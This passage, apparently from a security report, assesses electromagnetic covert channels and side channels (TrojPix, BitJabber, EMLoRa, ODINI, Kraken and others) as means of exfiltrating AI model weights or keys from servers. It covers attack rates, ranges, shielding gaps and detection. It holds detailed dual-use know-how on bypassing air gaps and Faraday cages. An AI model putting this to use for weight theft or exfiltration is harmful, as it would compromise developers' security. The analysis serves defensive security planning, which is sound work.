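| Greatest distance reported | 7 meters, at 100 bits per second | Over 8 meters with a glass panel, no rate given | 208 meters, for one packet |
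| Rights the program needs | Not stated | Normal user | Normal user |
| Time for a 256-bit key | 0.26 seconds | Under a thousandth of a second | Under a ten-thousandth of a second |
| Time for 1 terabyte | About 254 years | About 309 days | About 11 days |

More cautious estimates give longer transfer times, but these are still worrying. One terabyte would take about two and a half years at the rate BitJabber achieved through a wall, and 46 days at the rate of TrojPix's 10-megabyte transfer.

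These rates weaken RAND's assumption that the size of the weights helps to protect them. TrojPix's peak rate is more than 12,000 times USBee's best, so at that rate TrojPix could send a terabyte in about the time USBee would need to send 79 megabytes.

Smaller models have even less protection. Transmitting the 70-billion-weight model in MIRI's example would take about 22 days at BitJabber's highest rate, a little over three days at the rate of TrojPix's file transfer, and 19 hours at TrojPix's peak rate.

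A model's size still helps protect it from theft if the channel is slow enough. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take at least ten years over a channel that carries less than about 25,000 bits per second. RAMBO and USBee are well under that rate, but BitJabber and TrojPix are well over it. A company that relies on the size of its weights therefore has to show that no fast channel leads out of the machines that can read them.

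All three experiments used desktop equipment. AI servers differ from it in several ways, most of which make the attack harder, so an attacker could not necessarily copy a frontier model in 11 days.

### Whether an AI server has a display cable

An AI server usually has a monitor port. NVIDIA's *Connecting to DGX B200*, the instructions for a server with eight of the company's AI chips, describes a VGA connector at the front or back. A Supermicro diagram of a server for larger, rack-sized systems shows a small DisplayPort connector on the front panel.

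A video connector is a poor antenna without a cable, and administrators rarely need to plug one in because they can control the server over the network through a separate management chip. NVIDIA's *Connecting to DGX B300* describes a browser window that replaces the keyboard, screen and mouse, "just like you are using a physical monitor". An AI server in normal use therefore doesn't need the video cable that TrojPix uses as its transmitter.

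Technicians may still plug in a monitor for repairs and forget to unplug it. It is uncertain whether TrojPix would then work, because VGA is an older analog connection and Zhang and colleagues tested only digital cables, leaving other video connections for future work. Operators can easily avoid this uncertainty by removing any monitor cable they find. Zhang and colleagues also did not test what a server emits when its video output is active but nothing is plugged in.

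The workstations of the engineers who run the servers are a bigger concern. They have monitors, stay on for long periods and may stand near an outside wall. TrojPix applies much as published to any workstation that can open the weights, and passwords or keys are at risk even on one that can't. Keeping the weights off every machine with a monitor would remove the fastest known radio channel for leaking them, but not for leaking passwords or keys.

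### Server memory, metal cases and racks

Unplugging a cable does not prevent BitJabber or RAMBO, because both use memory, which every server has. But servers use a different kind of memory from the desktops in those tests, and much more of it. BitJabber's desktops had 8 gigabytes each and RAMBO's had 16. NVIDIA lists 2 terabytes of system memory for the DGX B200, plus 1,440 gigabytes on the AI chips. The chips' memory alone could hold an entire one-terabyte model, so a malicious program on one such server might have access to all of the weights.

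None of the three experiments measured the emissions of an AI server. More memory modules could mean more radiation for a program to shape. But a server running a large model uses its memory heavily, and Guri expected RAMBO to fail under heavy memory use. Zhan and colleagues propose defending against BitJabber by running a program that uses memory irregularly. An AI server's normal workload might provide some of this protection, but only while it is running.

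Metal also weakens the signal. BitJabber's range grew from about 3 meters to more than 8 when glass replaced a metal panel, so under the inverse-square law the panel had weakened the signal by at least 8 or 9 dB. Servers have metal cases and usually stand in metal cabinets, or racks, which add a little more shielding. Knighten, McLay and colleagues (2004), in *Cabinet shielding inherent in standard equipment racks*, found that racks not designed as shields can still provide useful shielding above a few hundred megahertz, where memory clocks operate.

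Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Shielding Characteristics of a Commercial 19-inch Rack-Based Cabinet*, measured a modest 5 to 10 dB or so of shielding for one commercial cabinet. Under the inverse-square law, that would shorten BitJabber's 3-meter range to roughly 1 to 1.7 meters. The receiver would have to be in the same aisle or a neighboring rack, which is an obstacle for an outsider but less of one for a dishonest technician.

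Cables can undo part of a cabinet's shielding. When Chen and colleagues led the cables out through the top of the cabinet, the emissions were likely to exceed the legal limit at one clock frequency. AI servers have many cables, although the fastest links between racks are often optical fiber, which does not radiate in the same way. An ordinary rack should therefore count as a little extra protection, far less than the roughly 100 dB that MIRI cites for purpose-built enclosures.

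### Thousands of machines emitting at once

A data center may have thousands of servers running side by side, compared with a handful of computers near a desktop in an office. *Estimating Electromagnetic Emissions from a Site Installation with Multiple Racks* describes the servers' combined radiation as a possible source of interference. Simulating a full room of racks in detail is not feasible, so the study proposes measuring one rack and using the result to predict the emissions of many.

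All this radiation is noise to someone trying to pick out one infected machine. Suppose a receiver is equally far from 100 identical servers, one of which is sending data. If the other 99 emit just as strongly at the same frequencies, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/99. By the Shannon–Hartley theorem, a channel a million hertz wide could then carry at most about 14,500 bits per second, and sending one terabyte would take more than 17 years.

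The example's assumptions favor the defender. A receiver next to the infected server would pick up its signal much more strongly than the other servers' signals, and servers of different makes emit at different frequencies. Published measurements are also less reassuring than the calculation. Zhang and colleagues put up to three working monitors within half a meter of the one running TrojPix, and the signal-to-noise ratio dropped by only about half a decibel. Three monitors don't represent a machine room well, but the result shows that similar equipment nearby doesn't necessarily drown out a signal.

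Specialists in these attacks share the doubts about realism. Yu, Fu and colleagues, including BitJabber co-author Zhenkai Zhang, write that earlier work on memory emissions is less convincing because it relied on an ideal radio environment and a fixed layout. They were thinking partly of offices. Data centers are noisier, and there are no published results from one for BitJabber, RAMBO or TrojPix.

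### Whether weeks of transmission would go unnoticed

TrojPix's longest reported file transfer lasted less than a minute. At the same rate, a terabyte would take 46 days, about 95,000 times as long. During that time, operators may restart the server, update its software or move it to other work, and each interruption would delay the transfer. The receiver also needs power and enough storage for the stolen data.

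A long transmission gives the defender many chances to notice it. If a monitoring system had only a 1% chance of detecting the signal in any given hour, and each hour were an independent chance, it would catch an 11-day transmission about 94% of the time and a 46-day transmission almost certainly, but it would hardly ever catch the much shorter transmission needed to steal a key.

Defenders could detect at least BitJabber by monitoring the frequencies around the memory clock, where Zhan and colleagues write that its signal shows up clearly. A defender can also put a receiver much closer to the servers than most attackers can. Detection software on the server is less promising, given the false alarms Guri found. A program that reads the entire weights file would not stand out either, because a server has to read the file to load the model.

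TrojPix would be conspicuous in a different way. On an office computer, it has to stop whenever someone uses the machine, so 11 days of transmission could take several weeks of nights and weekends. In an unattended server room, nobody would interrupt it, but a monitor has no reason to be connected there for weeks, and a passing technician can see the cable.

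## How far away the receiver can be

Organizations usually try to keep an attacker's receiver out of range by guarding a perimeter around the sensitive machines and banning unauthorized devices inside it, as the American 200-foot zones did in the 1950s. They assume that nobody outside can read the emissions. The published experiments suggest that a perimeter protects a very large model much better than it protects a key, because the signals that travel farthest also carry data the slowest. A perimeter does not protect against a receiver already inside it.

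### What a perimeter has to guarantee

For a perimeter to work, no unauthorized receiver can operate inside it, and no receiver outside it can collect the whole secret in the time available. In symbols, the condition on the outside is

C(d) × T < S, for every distance d beyond the perimeter

Here C(d) is the highest rate possible at distance d, T is the time the attacker has, and S is the size of the secret in bits.

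A fence can therefore be far enough away to protect one secret but too close to protect another. If the attacker has ten years, a terabyte is safe wherever the rate is below about 25,000 bits per second. A 256-bit key used for a single day is safe only where the rate is below 0.003 bits per second, more than eight million times lower.

The distance at which a channel becomes that slow is hard to establish by experiment. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, the Shannon–Hartley theorem simplifies to

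C ≈ 1.44 × P ÷ N₀

where P is the signal power that reaches the receiver and N₀ is the noise power in each hertz of bandwidth. A receiver that gets a quarter of the power therefore needs four times as long for each bit. A tested distance describes one combination of transmitter, antenna, rate, noise and obstacles, and changing any of them changes the distance.

### Slow signals travel farther

LoRa, short for "long range", is a radio standard for small battery-powered devices such as environmental sensors. It spreads each piece of data over a band of frequencies and a relatively long time. A receiver programmed with the pattern can add the scattered energy back together, while the noise mostly does not add up, so the receiver can read signals much weaker than the noise.

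In *When LoRa Meets EMR* (2021), Shen, Liu and colleagues applied this idea to computer memory, which BitJabber and RAMBO also use. They called the channel EMLoRa. They used an inexpensive portable radio with a small antenna as the receiver, and counted a distance as in range only if at least 90% of data packets arrived correctly. The longest outdoor ranges were 72.5 meters at 14 bits per second and 137 meters at 1.25 bits per second. Machines with two other types of memory reached 95 and 73.5 meters at the lower rate.

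The older GSMem attack, run at the same rates and with the same small antenna, reached 3.5 meters at 14 bits per second and 8 meters at 1.25. The newer attack's better encoding and signal processing extended the range 17 to 21 times without any stronger emission from the computer. A perimeter based on GSMem's tested range would have been more than a hundred meters too close to the computer.

Shen and colleagues also estimate a range of 250 meters for a server. They extrapolated this from measurements in a room with a clear path of only about 15 meters.

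Extending the range from 72.5 to 137 meters meant cutting the data rate by about nine-tenths. The inverse-square law predicts a range of about 240 meters at the lower rate. Signals close to the ground often weaken faster than that law predicts, which may explain part of the shortfall.

Shen and colleagues tested a perimeter directly by putting a transmitting laptop in a building with reinforced concrete walls and five receivers 30 to 120 meters outside. At 1.25 bits per second, three receivers lost no packets, the one at 117 meters lost 11%, and the one at 120 meters, with trees in the way, lost 53%. The farthest receiver was about twice as far away as the 200-foot rule required, but an attacker could still have assembled a key there by repeating the lost packets.

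*TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a video cable as the transmitter and ordinary commercial LoRa equipment as the receiver. The maximum speed and range that others quote for this attack, 21,600 bits per second and 87.5 meters, came from different settings. In an office 40 meters long, the fastest setting still delivered about 21,000 bits per second at the far end. On an outdoor playground, that setting stopped working at 53 meters, and reaching 87.5 meters took a setting nearly 19 times slower. A third version, with a different radio as the receiver, reached 112 to 132 meters at 180 bits per second.

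These outdoor ranges are a little high, because Sun and colleagues recorded the farthest point where any packet arrived intact. The table gives their results for HDMI cables and the best EMLoRa results.

| Channel, outdoors | Rate, in bits per second | Greatest distance | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPEST-LoRa, fastest setting | 21,600 | 53 meters | 0.01 seconds | About 12 years |
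| TEMPEST-LoRa, longest range with LoRa equipment | 1,160 | 87.5 meters | 0.2 seconds | About 220 years |
| TEMPEST-LoRa, other radio | 180 | 112 meters | 1.4 seconds | About 1,400 years |
| EMLoRa | 14 | 72.5 meters | 18 seconds | About 18,000 years |
| EMLoRa | 1.25 | 137 meters | 3.4 minutes | About 200,000 years |

All of these channels could deliver a key in minutes, but a terabyte would take more than ten years. The much faster TrojPix may be an exception, even beyond 100 meters. MIRI's example of a smaller model, with 70 billion weights, would take about ten months at the rate TEMPEST-LoRa kept up across the 40-meter office.

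Walls can greatly shorten these distances. Sun and colleagues put a receiver 10 meters from the monitor, with two 25-centimeter concrete walls in between. The received signal was only a few decibels stronger than the weakest their equipment could read in the distance tests, so the walls had removed most of the margin that let the signal cross the playground. A single 30-centimeter exterior wall, with the receiver 15 meters away, weakened the signal less. At 10 meters, the signal also varied by up to about 11 dB depending on how the cable lay and where the receiver was.

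### Receivers inside the perimeter

Short-range channels become useful when the receiver is inside the perimeter. USBee has a range of 9 to 30 feet, BitJabber works through an office wall, and researchers have recorded leakage from a graphics chip at one meter. These ranges are all too short to cross a parking lot, but any of them could cover the distance to a neighboring desk or rack.

The receiver may be a device that somebody carries in every day. Bari and Sen assume in *NoiseHopper* that the attacker uses an employee's or visitor's phone or radio, or a hidden bug. The device then passes the data on over an ordinary connection. Their channel reached about 5.5 meters, at up to 100,000 bits per second, and worked through a 15-centimeter wall. The transmitter was a small microcontroller of the kind found in embedded devices, so the result doesn't show how far away a server's signal could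 be received.

The phone's owner may be unaware of the attack. *MAGNETO* (2018) describes an attacker who infects an employee's phone through an email attachment, a website or an app. The phone then picks up the computer's signal while lying on the desk beside it. The malicious app needs access only to the phone's magnetic sensor, which many harmless apps use for compass directions. Searching visitors for radio equipment would not reveal the app.

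Commercial equipment near the site could also serve as the receiver. Sun and colleagues note that LoRa gateways, which collect data from sensors and forward it over the internet, already operate in many cities, and that outsiders can use some of them freely. An attacker who used one might never have to approach the building. According to Sun and colleagues, existing rules for air-gapped networks concentrate on disconnecting the computers and do not require organizations to remove other people's wireless equipment within, say, 100 meters. The team took all its measurements with its own receivers and did not demonstrate an attack through someone else's gateway.

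Data centers raise a different problem, because several companies may share one building. In a September 2026 Lawfare article, *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman warned about colocation, in which companies lease racks in the same facility and share its power, cooling and network connections. They write that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers and roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An American company could be training its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese tenant subject to Beijing's intelligence laws.

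Colocation relies on locked racks, keycards, cameras and access logs to keep tenants apart. Shah and Feldman argue that somebody with regular access could get around these. Technicians, many of them short-term local contractors, constantly swap servers, and one could plant surveillance equipment or replace a component with an altered one. Tenants may not know whom to worry about, since data center owners rarely advertise who else rents space on the floor.

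Shah and Feldman write about physical access in general and do not mention radio emissions or cite a case in which one tenant stole another's model. But their argument bears directly on the perimeter assumption, because a neighbor in a shared building is inside the perimeter with the landlord's permission. A leased rack also provides what a hidden receiver usually lacks, which is a power supply, a network connection and a way to run for a year without seeming odd.

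They recommend that companies handling frontier models at least find out who their neighbors are, and that regulators set standards for access, staff screening and hardware checks. The US government issued a rule in January 2025 that would have required, among other things, separate servers for model weights, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead. Separate servers would do little against a receiver in the next rack. An AI company can avoid the problem by using a building, or at least a room, that it doesn't share.

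### What metal stops and what it lets through

If an organization cannot move its perimeter outward, it can put the computer in a Faraday cage, an enclosure of conducting metal that blocks radio waves. Shen and colleagues tested EMLoRa on a server inside a cage of thick aluminum foil, which they rate at about 70 dB of shielding, with the receiver in other rooms behind concrete walls. The signal was readable at eleven of twelve positions without the cage and at nine with it. At five of those nine, it still carried more than 8.6 bits per second.

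The foil probably leaked more than its rating suggests, possibly through gaps and seams in the homemade cage. Under the inverse-square law, a loss of 70 dB would divide the range by about 3,000, cutting even the estimated 250 meters to 8 centimeters, too short to reach another room. In a separate test, Shen and colleagues simulated attenuation by adding noise to a recording made close to the computer. EMLoRa tolerated up to 78 dB, which is 22 dB less than the 100 dB that good enclosures provide. The researchers expect that better receiving equipment could make up the difference, but they did not test this.

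Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through metal that would stop radio waves, and the reason is skin depth. When a changing field enters a metal, it drives currents that oppose it, so the field weakens as it goes deeper. The skin depth δ is the depth at which the field has dropped to about 37% of its strength at the surface, a loss of 8.7 dB:

δ = √(ρ ÷ (π f μ))

Here ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency and μ is its magnetic permeability, a measure of how strongly the metal responds to magnetic fields. In copper, the skin depth is about 3 thousandths of a millimeter at 500 million hertz and about 9 millimeters at 50 hertz. A one-millimeter copper sheet is hundreds of skin depths thick for the radio signal, so the signal can get out only through gaps. For the 50-hertz field, the same sheet is about a tenth of a skin depth thick and absorbs roughly 1 dB.

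Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) built a covert channel on this effect in *ODINI*. Their program makes a computer's processor alternate between heavy work and rest, which changes the current it draws and therefore the magnetic field around its power wires. They calculated that closed metal boxes with walls up to 3 millimeters thick would weaken fields below 50 hertz by at most 5 dB. The program needs no administrator rights and works from inside a virtual machine.

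ODINI reports a speed of 40 bits per second and a range of 1.5 meters, but its error measurements do not support that speed at that distance. At 40 bits per second, transmission was free of errors only within about 10 centimeters, and at 20 centimeters 20% to 30% of the bits were wrong. At 1 meter, the usable rate was about 1 bit per second, with no errors from a server and error rates of 10% to 20% from two smaller computers. One plot shows a short sequence from the server arriving at 1.5 meters at 5 bits per second, but this fits poorly with the 20% error rate that Guri and colleagues measured for the same server at 1.2 meters and 1 bit per second.

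The evidence that a signal can get through a Faraday cage is also weaker than the headline suggests. Guri and colleagues put a desktop computer inside a cage and, from 1 meter away, detected a single steady tone 4.8 dB above the background. They report no data rate or error rate for transmission through the cage.

MAGNETO uses the same kind of signal with a smartphone as the receiver, and it is slower still. It reached 5 bits per second without errors only when the phone was within 3 centimeters of the computer. At 5 centimeters, it reached 1 bit per second without errors. At 12.5 centimeters, the rate was 0.2 bits per second, with 10% of the bits wrong. Beyond 15 centimeters, the background was stronger than the signal. Putting the phone in a Faraday bag, a pouch that blocks its radio connections, lowered the signal-to-noise ratio at 7 centimeters only slightly, from 7.2 to 5.6 dB.

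Skin depth also keeps these channels slow. A signal that stays below 50 hertz has a bandwidth of at most 50 hertz, so it can carry no more than 200 bits per second when it is 15 times as strong as the noise. Reaching 25,000 bits per second at the same signal-to-noise ratio would take a bandwidth of about 6,000 hertz. At 6,000 hertz, 3 millimeters of copper absorb more than 30 dB, so the faster part of the signal would be heavily weakened. The sensors in phones also limit the speed, because they typically take 50 to 150 readings a second and cannot follow anything much faster.

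A magnetic field of this kind weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance reduces the field to an eighth. In the ODINI measurements, one desktop's field fell by a factor of about seven between 40 and 80 centimeters, close to the predicted factor of eight.

At 1 bit per second, SPECTER's best rate, these channels can send a 256-bit key in about four minutes. Even at 40 bits per second, a terabyte would take more than 6,000 years. Magnetic channels are therefore a real concern for keys but irrelevant to the theft of a large model. Shielding against them requires special alloys such as mu-metal, and Guri and colleagues describe magnetically shielded rooms as expensive and weighing several tons. Keeping phones half a meter from the computer is much cheaper and would defeat MAGNETO as published, whereas the signal would still reach a phone in a Faraday bag.

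### Beaming energy at a device

In the attacks described so far, the target supplies all the energy in the signal. An attacker can also direct a radio beam at a device and study what comes back. The output of components such as amplifiers and power converters is not exactly proportional to their input, so they mix the incoming wave with the device's own signals, and some of the mixture radiates back out. This can reveal low-frequency signals that would hardly radiate by themselves, and it requires no malicious software in the device.

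Yan, Shao and colleagues tested 11 household and office devices in *Injected and Leaked*, presented at USENIX Security in August 2026. They recovered the sound playing in wireless headphones from up to 6 meters away, and from 30 meters after adding an amplifier to their transmitter. With better receiving equipment, they could tell the speed of a fan from 10 meters and the brightness of a lamp from 5 meters. They picked up calls on a desk phone from up to 3 meters. For two microphones, whose internal signals are much weaker, the limit was about 30 centimeters.

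These ranges depend on the attacker's equipment even more than those of an ordinary covert channel. By Yan and colleagues' formula, the range grows with the square root of the injected voltage. Doubling the range takes four times the voltage, and so sixteen times the power, because the wave has to travel to the target and back. A stronger beam is also easier for a defender to detect. Yan and colleagues suggest monitoring for unexpected radio signals as one defense. In their test, twisting a speaker's two wires together reduced the leak by about 11 dB.

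The study does not show that an attacker could read model weights this way. The devices leaked sound, motor speed and power use, which change slowly compared with the data in a computer. Yan and colleagues leave the communication signals inside computers to future work.

Awal and Rahman (2026), in *ShieldBypass*, tested a device closer to a computer, although not a server. They covered a small processor with each of three shielding materials and ran one of three programs on it: an idle loop, a blinking light or heavy arithmetic. With the shields on, they could no longer tell the programs apart well from the processor's own emissions, but they still could from reflections of a radio signal they injected. The shields were designed for certain frequencies and let others through. The probe was right outside the shield, and telling three programs apart is very far from reading data, so the result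 is a warning about how engineers test shields and does not establish an attack range.

### Busy machines and busy rooms

Most of the distances above come from tests of a single transmitting machine in a laboratory, an office or an open field. In a data center, heavy workloads and emissions from other machines should shorten the range, as they should for BitJabber and RAMBO.

Other computation on the transmitting machine interferes with the signal. EMLoRa slows from 14 to 6 and then to 1.25 bits per second as the processor gets busier. *MAGNETO* reports that the signal-to-noise ratio at 5 centimeters fell from 9 to 3.4 dB while the computer was calculating prime numbers. In the ODINI tests the loss was smaller, about 2 to 4 dB. None of these experiments used an AI server.

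The evidence on interference from neighboring machines is less reassuring for the defender. Shen and colleagues tested their transmitting laptop in a library computer room while 40 identical desktops, whose memory ran at the same frequency, wrote to memory continuously. Even with added noise equivalent to 62 dB of attenuation, more than 95% of the packets arrived. EMLoRa's decoding spreads the interference from other computers thinly across its band, so a slow channel like this may work in a crowded room where a fast one would fail. However, a large data center has far more machines than the room tested.

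The same experiments suggest that a defender should put the monitor in the room with the machines, because a monitor at the fence could miss a transmission that a receiver beyond the fence can read. Shen and colleagues built two detectors for EMLoRa, and the better one at low signal strength missed more than half of the transmissions once the signal had weakened by more than 22 dB. The intended receiver, which has the signal's pattern, could still read it after it had weakened by 78 dB.

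## Kraken: what a GPU's emissions reveal about weights

The covert channels described so far all need malicious software on the target machine. A machine without it also leaks information, because a chip's emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing, and in an AI chip those numbers include the weights. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) used this side channel to recover all 288 weights in one layer of a small network, with a probe beside the chip. From a meter away, it could only narrow down three individual weights in a language model with about a billion.

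### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

Running a model consists mostly of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. The chip keeps each running total in a register, a small storage slot next to its arithmetic units. Writing a new total flips some of the register's bits. Each flip draws a little current, so the emission at that moment is stronger when more bits flip.

Suppose an attacker knows the input and wants to find the weight, which is either 3 or 5, and the register starts at zero each time. If the weight is 3, inputs of 3 and 5 give products of 9 (1001 in binary) and 15 (1111), which flip two bits and four bits respectively. If the weight is 5, the same inputs give 15 (1111) and 25 (11001), which flip four bits and three. So if the emission is stronger for the input of 5 than for the input of 3, the weight must be 3.

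A real chip does many other things at the same time, and the noise from them hides such small differences. The attacker therefore measures the emission for many known inputs, predicts the number of flips for every candidate value, and calculates how well each candidate's predictions match the measurements. The usual score is the correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

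Wrong candidates also match a little by chance, but with N measurements their scores are typically only about 1/√N. If the right candidate's true score is 0.01, it can't be told apart from the wrong ones after 10,000 measurements, because they typically score about 0.01 too. After a million measurements, the wrong candidates' scores have shrunk to about 0.001 and the right candidate stands out.

Researchers first used side channels in the 1990s to extract cryptographic keys from devices such as smart cards. The statistical method is practical because it recovers a secret in small pieces. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, so testing eight weights one after another takes about 524,000 guesses, while testing all eight together would take 2¹²⁸, more than any computer can make. To test weights one at a time, the attacker needs the chip to produce an intermediate result that depends on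 only one unknown weight. Much of the difficulty in the experiments below comes from this condition.

### CSI NN: whole networks from small chips

In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) recovered complete neural networks in this way from two microcontrollers, the small processors used in wearables and household devices. They opened the chip's package to get cleaner measurements and fed the networks random inputs.

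Their largest example was a network that recognizes handwritten digits, with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each and about 279,000 weights. The reconstructed copy was right 98.15% of the time, compared with 98.16% for the original. For a network that classifies small color photographs, the copy was right 78.11% of the time and the original 78.47%.

The copies worked even though the recovered weights were not exact. In one case, Batina and colleagues recovered 0.890625 where the true value was 0.89. Unlike an encryption key, a neural network tolerates small errors, so in this respect it is an easier target.

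It is uncertain how far that tolerance extends. One layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so an attacker with slightly wrong weights for the first layer makes predictions for the second from slightly wrong inputs. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, simulated this and concluded that current methods of recovering weights are inefficient because errors spread between layers. CSI NN did not have this problem, but its networks had only a few layers, while large language models have dozens.

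Batina and colleagues found that the effort of recovering weights grows in proportion to the size of the network. That favors an attacker whose target is small, such as a network on a smart watch. But a model with a trillion weights is about 3.6 million times as large as their digit recognizer, and it runs on chips that perform far more operations at once.

### Architecture leaks farther than weights

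CSI NN recovered both the weights and the architecture, meaning the number, types and sizes of the layers and how they connect. The architecture is much easier to detect because it determines what the chip does over comparatively long stretches of time, while a weight changes only the fine detail of a single operation. Batina and colleagues could count the neurons in a small network just by looking at a recording. They identified the function each neuron applies to its total by how long it took, which ranged from about 6 microseconds for the simplest function to about 814 for the slowest.

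The same is true of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia and Xiao, 2021) showed that a $3 sensor on a GPU's power cable was enough to work out a network's detailed layout. That attack required access to the cable. In February 2026, *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues) presented ModelSpy, an attack that reconstructed architectures from up to 6 meters away.

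ModelSpy identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and their settings with 94.0%, averaged over five consumer GPUs. In distance tests on one of these GPUs, accuracy at 5 meters was still about 87% for layers and 82% for settings, but at 7 meters the accuracy for layers fell to 42%. A concrete wall made little difference, and a preliminary test with a larger antenna worked from more than 10 meters. Xiao and colleagues tested single GPUs in desktop computers. They expect a large language model spread over several GPUs to be harder to attack, because each GPU emits its own signal, and they leave that case to future work.

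A model's architecture can be described in so little data that its size doesn't protect it from theft. But a thief who has only the architecture lacks the trained weights, and can use it mainly to plan other attacks. Xiao and colleagues used their reconstructed architectures to design images that fool a classifier. These images succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than images designed using a mixture of standard architectures.

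According to Horváth and colleagues, every published method for recovering a model's weights either assumes that the attacker knows the architecture or recovers the architecture first. The results at 6 meters are therefore a first step toward stealing a model, but they provide very little evidence of how far away anyone could read the weights.

### BarraCUDA and Kraken beside the chip

For several years, physical attacks on GPUs recovered architectures but no weights. A GPU runs many strands of computation at once, and their timing shifts slightly from run to run, which blurs the measurements. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to overcome this problem, in *BarraCUDA*. They attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers for products such as cameras and drones, and recovered 9,564 weights and other learned numbers from one and 316 from the other.

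This took up to 20 million measurements on the first module, collected over ten days, and up to 3 million on the second. The attacker also needs to know the architecture, have an identical device to practice on, and have full physical access to the target. Horvath and colleagues removed the heat sinks and cooled the modules with an external fan.

The same measurements can serve for many weights, so the number of measurements need not grow with the model, but the computation does. Each 16-bit weight took about six minutes, or about 40 days for 9,564 weights on a single machine. At that rate, a trillion weights would take 11 million years, or 11 years on a million machines. On the second module, most of the deeper layers mix four 8-bit weights into each result, which raises the number of combinations from 256 to 4.3 billion.

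Horvath and colleagues write that they lacked the computing resources to recover their whole test model, which has millions of weights, but that a well-funded company or state would have enough. They expect the method to extend to data center GPUs but to require more resources, since these GPUs have many more processing units and might need several probes. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access.

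*Kraken*, released in March 2026 by a team that overlapped with BarraCUDA's, brought the method closer to how large models run. BarraCUDA had attacked a GPU's general-purpose units, but modern AI software relies on Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. More parallel work usually means more noise, but Horvath and colleagues could use some of it because a Tensor Core multiplies the same weight by several inputs simultaneously. Predicting the combined effect of these multiplications gave a better match than predicting just one.

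They tested this on the Jetson Orin Nano, one of the two modules from the earlier work, using a two-layer network, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer. The paper gives two averages for the number of measurements needed per weight, 300,000 and 100,000, and does not reconcile them. A network uses each weight repeatedly, and when the researchers combined data from three of those uses, they identified one weight after only about 10,000 measurements.

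*BarraCUDA* reports an average of 300,000 measurements and a maximum of 3 million for the 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano. Horvath and colleagues compare their own averages with the "millions" of measurements that BarraCUDA required, which overstates the improvement. The improvement is still real, since *Kraken* attacked a more parallel part of the chip at a higher clock speed, but it may be closer to a factor of three than to ten or more.

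The attack also depended on choosing the network's inputs. The researchers set most of them to zero, so each result depended on a single weight with 256 possible values. Without this control, they would have had to guess four weights at once and would probably have needed more measurements.

### One meter away, through glass

*Kraken*'s second experiment used a nearby antenna to record emissions without touching the chip. The target was an Nvidia RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model from Meta. The model does one full pass through its layers for every token it generates. Horvath and colleagues could easily count these passes in the signal and see that the computation took longer when the card handled more requests together.

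They then looked for the weights from 100 centimeters away, through glass. They made 2 million measurements, 500 for each of 4,000 different inputs. They assumed they already knew the first seven weights in a group of eight and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. They did this once in each of three matrices (tables of weights) in the model's first layer.

| Matrix | Rank of the true value among 5,106 candidates |
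|---|---|
| Query | 1st |
| Key | 5th |
| Value | 12th |

By chance, the true value would land in the top twelve about once in 425 attempts, so three such results are good evidence that the weights affect the signal at this distance. They would be weaker evidence if the researchers had tried many other weights and picked these examples, and the paper does not report how many they tried.

The attack recovered only one of the three weights correctly. An attacker who didn't already know the weights could not have told which one was right, and would have had three lists of likely values. The top candidates might still be good enough if they were numerically close to the true values, but the paper does not report how close they were.

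An attacker who doesn't know the other seven weights also has to guess their combined contribution, which raises the search from 5,106 candidates to as many as 18 trillion for each weight. That contribution would also have to stay fixed while the input to the target weight varied. This is hard to arrange in a language model, which converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer, so somebody typing prompts cannot set individual inputs as the researchers did on the small network. Horvath and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to target the separate multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, which they have not done themselves.

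Three weights are a tiny sample of a model with about a billion, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The attack would also get harder with distance. At 10 meters, where the signal would have a hundredth of the power, the same uncertain result would take about 200 million measurements. A server's metal case would increase that number further, since metal blocks far more of the signal than the glass in this test.

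Kraken describes the distant attack as a proof of concept that is "not yet practical" to exploit. It adds that recovering every layer of a model remains difficult even from beside the chip, largely because of the computing power required.

| | CSI NN | BarraCUDA | Kraken, beside the chip | Kraken, at 1 meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Two microcontrollers | Two Jetson modules | Jetson Orin Nano | RTX 4090 |
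| What the attack recovered | Architecture and weights of several small networks | 9,564 and 316 learned numbers | 288 weights | One weight of three attempted, with seven others known for each |
| Measurements | Up to about 50,000 | Up to 20 million and 3 million | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | 2 million |

Adnan Rakin of Binghamton University, who works on side-channel attacks, wrote in April 2026 on the blog Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can recover weights reliably at the scale of a large language model. He suggests that attackers should settle for a model that behaves like the original. They could use the side channel to learn general facts, such as how many weights are zero or how many bits each one takes up, and use those facts to train a copy. Nobody has yet demonstrated this approach on a frontier model, and it assumes that the attacker has some of the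 training data, which Rakin concedes may be unrealistic.

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026) concerns extracting users' prompts and the model's output, a smaller target than the weights. These are a few thousand characters long, so their size protects them as little as it protects a password.

### Fine-tuned models are smaller targets

An attacker may not need all the weights. Many companies take an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purpose. A common method is Low-Rank Adaptation, or LoRA (no relation to the LoRa radio standard). It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them:

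W′ = W + B × A

Here W is one of the model's original matrices, W′ is the fine-tuned version, and B and A are two narrow matrices that contain everything the company added. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With a typical size of 8 on their narrow side, B and A together hold 65,536 weights, 256 times fewer. The attacker can download W, so they have to extract only B and A.

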